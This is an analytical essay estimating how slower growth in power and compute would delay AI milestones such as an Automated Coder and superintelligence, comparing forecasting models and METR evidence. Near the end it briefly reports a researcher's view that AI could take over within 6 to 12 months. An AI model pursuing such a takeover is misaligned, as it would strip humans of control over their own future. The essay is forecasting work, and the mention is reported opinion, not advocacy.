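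The original version extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It then simulates how quickly a leading developer reaches that level, given its training compute, experiment compute, human staff and AI labor. Automated coding lets the developer run experiments faster, and better research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) makes each experiment more useful.

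Energy is listed with chip production, investment and recruitment as a reason the inputs to AI progress might grow more slowly. The model has no separate variable for energy, so users have to lower the compute inputs by hand to test a power shortage.

With Eli Lifland's median settings, the model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the group's model for AI 2027. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years. Counting experiment compute as an input to software progress added another year, and weaker effects from early automation added two. Changes to other estimates made up the rest.

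The one-year delay therefore includes the effects of every cause of slower compute growth, plus slower hiring. Some other assumptions change the date more. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's co-author, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. When he switched to ordinary exponential growth, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date moved earlier, to 2030.

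### Ten times less research compute

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate the leading AI's training run explicitly, partly to study policies that reduce compute. Using this approach, the group estimated that a developer with a tenth of its research compute would make progress about six times more slowly than one whose compute and staff are frozen at their current level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Research compute covers experiments, automated researchers and final training runs, and the cut applies equally to all three.

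A tenfold cut in compute slows progress tenfold only at first. The developer keeps its best model but adds to that model's training at a tenth of the old rate. Better software then makes each new unit of compute count for more, so progress speeds up again until it matches the rate at which software improves.

Software is also improving more slowly than before, for two reasons. The developer runs fewer experiments, which reduces its research effort by some factor *k*. And to reach any given level of ability with less hardware, it needs better software than it would have needed otherwise, so it has already used up more of the easy ideas. If *N* is the overall slowdown, its software at that level has to be 10/*N* times as good, and

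*N = k × (10 ÷ N)^β*, which gives *N = (k × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))*

β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If they never get harder, *N* equals *k*. If they get harder very quickly, *N* approaches 10. As an illustration, β = 1 and *k* = 3.6 give exactly 6.

A power shortage would rarely look like this. Unless a grid operator disconnects working data centers, a developer keeps its existing compute and adds less than it planned. The gap between planned and actual compute starts at zero and widens as the missing chips add up.

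The delay depends heavily on when the compute slowdown starts. In an earlier run with Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrived in early 2030 by default. Stopping all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delayed it to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year, to March 2031.

### One power shortfall in both models

Suppose a developer's research compute would otherwise grow 3.3× a year after 2026, as OpenAI's did in the past. If power grows only 1.5× a year, research compute grows 2.1× a year instead.

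In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which compute grows. If that factor falls from 3.3 to 2.1, progress that would have taken one year takes 1.6 years (ln 3.3 ÷ ln 2.1 = 1.6).

The AI Futures Model is too complicated to run by hand, but the sixfold estimate provides a rough substitute. Ten to the power of 0.78 is 6, so assume that the speed of progress at a given level of ability varies with research compute to the power of 0.78. For a milestone three years away, the calculation is:

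1. Without the shortage, the speed of progress grows 3.3^0.78 = 2.5× a year. In three years the developer makes as much progress as it would in about 16.4 years with its 2026 compute.
2. With the shortage, speed grows 2.1^0.78 = 1.8× a year. The same progress takes 4.1 years, a delay of 1.1 years.

This shortcut reproduces the group's results fairly well. If compute growth stops at the start of 2027, the shortcut puts the Automated Coder in 2039, as the full model does. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the shortcut gives a wait of 1.9 years, compared with 2.2 in the full model.

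| Date of the milestone without the shortage | Delay, Whitfill and colleagues | Delay, shortcut for the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.6 years | 0.2 years |
| End of 2029 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| End of 2034 | 4.9 years | 4.1 years |

The models differ most, in relative terms, on the nearest date. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software progress adjusts immediately to slower growth in compute. In the AI Futures Model, the developer's progress barely slows in the first year because it still has nearly all the compute it would otherwise have had.

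The last row probably overstates the effect of power. It compares the shortage with compute that grows 3.3× a year for eight years, a 14,000-fold increase that nobody could pay for without an economic transformation. The AI Futures Project expected the growth of experiment compute to slow from about 3× a year to about 2× by 2030 if AGI didn't arrive first, so its forecast already includes most of the slowdown that a power shortage would cause. Compared with that forecast, power that grows 1.5× a year would delay a milestone expected at the end of 2029 by only about five months.

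### Replacing compute with AI labor

Neither column of the table allows for AI researchers becoming so productive that hardware hardly matters. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* examines that possibility. Once AI fully automates AI research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to software research, which Forethought calls *r*. Each round of improvement comes faster than the last if *r* is above 1, while progress slows after an initial jump if it is below 1. *r* is lower when ideas get harder to find and when researchers duplicate each other's work. Even with *r* above 1, the acceleration ends as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do.

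In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues test how much their forecast depends on labor by adding human researchers to their second equation. They use an estimate for OpenAI that gives labor two thirds of the weight in software research and experiment compute one third. OpenAI's staff had grown 1.6× a year. If that growth continued, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so the forecast would hardly change.

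With the same weights, research labor would have to grow about 4× a year to fully offset compute growing 2.1× instead of 3.3×. No company can hire at that rate for long, but AI labor could grow faster. If software progress cut the compute needed to run an AI researcher to a third each year, 2.1× more compute would run about six times as many AI researchers. On these assumptions, a power shortage would cause no delay once AI did most of the research.

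The equation's weak point is that it lets labor replace experiments without limit. In practice, a researcher with an idea for training large models still has to train something to find out whether it works. Under the AI Futures Project's settings, which account for this, a hundredfold increase in coding labor only about doubles research effort, while a tenfold increase in experiment compute raises it about 2.5-fold. No amount of coding labor can raise research effort more than 15-fold.

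Better research taste is a more promising substitute, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, 38% of simulations produced a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. In the median case, though, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

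This difference matters a great deal when hardware is fixed. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first one. If each takes 70% as long as the last, roughly what the group assumed for AI 2027, ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first. A power shortage would lengthen the slower path by years, while the faster one might finish before developers could connect another power plant.

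### Evidence on each side

The best evidence that AI progress can be faster than growth in compute is METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR found that the combined test score of Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The yearly gain went from about 15 points to about 29.

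METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help.

If METR is right, time horizons and other measures of ability no longer have to rise in proportion to compute. But the public report omits the evidence about training compute, and METR called the 80% figure a guess. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9×. The finding doesn't show that Anthropic could have done the same with less electricity, because its AI systems that do research, and their experiments, run on chips too.

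METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that measured the effect of AI on research directly. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8×. This kind of work would help in a power shortage, because a faster fine-tuning program lets a developer do more with the same chips. However, the experiment covered a single task with a clear measure of success, which is lacking when developers choose what to train next.

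Estimates of AI's effect on everyday coding vary much more. Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. An earlier METR study found a speedup of 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. On research taste, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at tasks with checkable answers.

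The recent trend in time horizons is also hard to explain by compute alone. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 months, and Lifland estimated 4.5. Under the model by Whitfill and colleagues, research compute would have had to grow about 8× a year to produce a 4-month doubling time, far faster than chip sales grew.

Kokotajlo suggested an explanation in which compute still drives progress. From 2024, developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, from a very small base. They could increase the compute for that stage much faster than their total compute, but only until it made up most of the total. The pace of progress should then fall back toward the long-run trend. He argued this in December 2025, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that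 progress has since sped up instead.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* hypothesizes that the most important algorithmic advances depend on compute. If an improvement helps large models far more than small ones, a developer that can run only small experiments may never discover it. Epoch AI tested past improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the original. A test at that scale can identify improvements that help small models, but it can't measure how much the other improvements would help models as large as today's leading ones.

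Further measurements may not settle the question soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. To measure time horizons, METR has to pay people to do the tasks for comparison, and a month-long task costs far more than an hour-long one.

### Near dates and distant dates

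The forecasters changed their dates substantially during 2026, mostly to earlier ones. In the first-quarter update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in time horizons and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a higher bar, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

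None of these revisions came from new estimates of power. As of August, the group hadn't updated the model's compute inputs since December 2025. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had become more optimistic about AI investment in the meantime.

Electricity supply can change an arrival date in 2027 only slightly, because developers will do that year's research mostly with data centers that are already running or nearly finished. In the table, the shortage delays a milestone at the end of 2027 by two to seven months. A developer could shorten the delay by serving fewer customers and giving the power to its researchers, although the customers help pay for the chips.

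A shortage could still greatly lengthen the wait between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's earlier settings, superintelligence arrived 1.3 years after the Automated Coder. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, that gap grew to four years, although the Automated Coder arrived only a year later. Someone may therefore be right to expect automated research in 2027 but expect superintelligence years too early.

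For dates around 2028 to 2030, the outcome depends on sites that developers are planning or building now. This dependence is easy to miss in one of the group's simpler methods, which doesn't include compute. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI doubled the speed of coding, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. But the five-month doubling time comes from a period when compute was growing very quickly, and it may not last if that growth slows.

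Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, made this kind of adjustment explicitly. In February they found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, which would put the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's own contribution to research, they expected superintelligence to take longer than this because training compute and staff would grow more slowly. By August they had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

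Other forecasters give dates before and after this period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many others remain skeptical. A power shortage could move Patel's date by a year or two but could hardly affect a timeline as short as Christiano's.

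A forecast of advanced AI in the mid-2030s has to account for the whole shortage, which adds four to five years in the table if power grows 1.5× a year throughout. But the supply also has time to change by then. A gas turbine that a developer reserves in 2026 for delivery in 2031 arrives too late for a milestone in 2028 but well before one in 2035. Forecasts for the 2030s are therefore the most sensitive to how fast power grows, and the growth rate that planned sites suggest today is least certain to hold for them.
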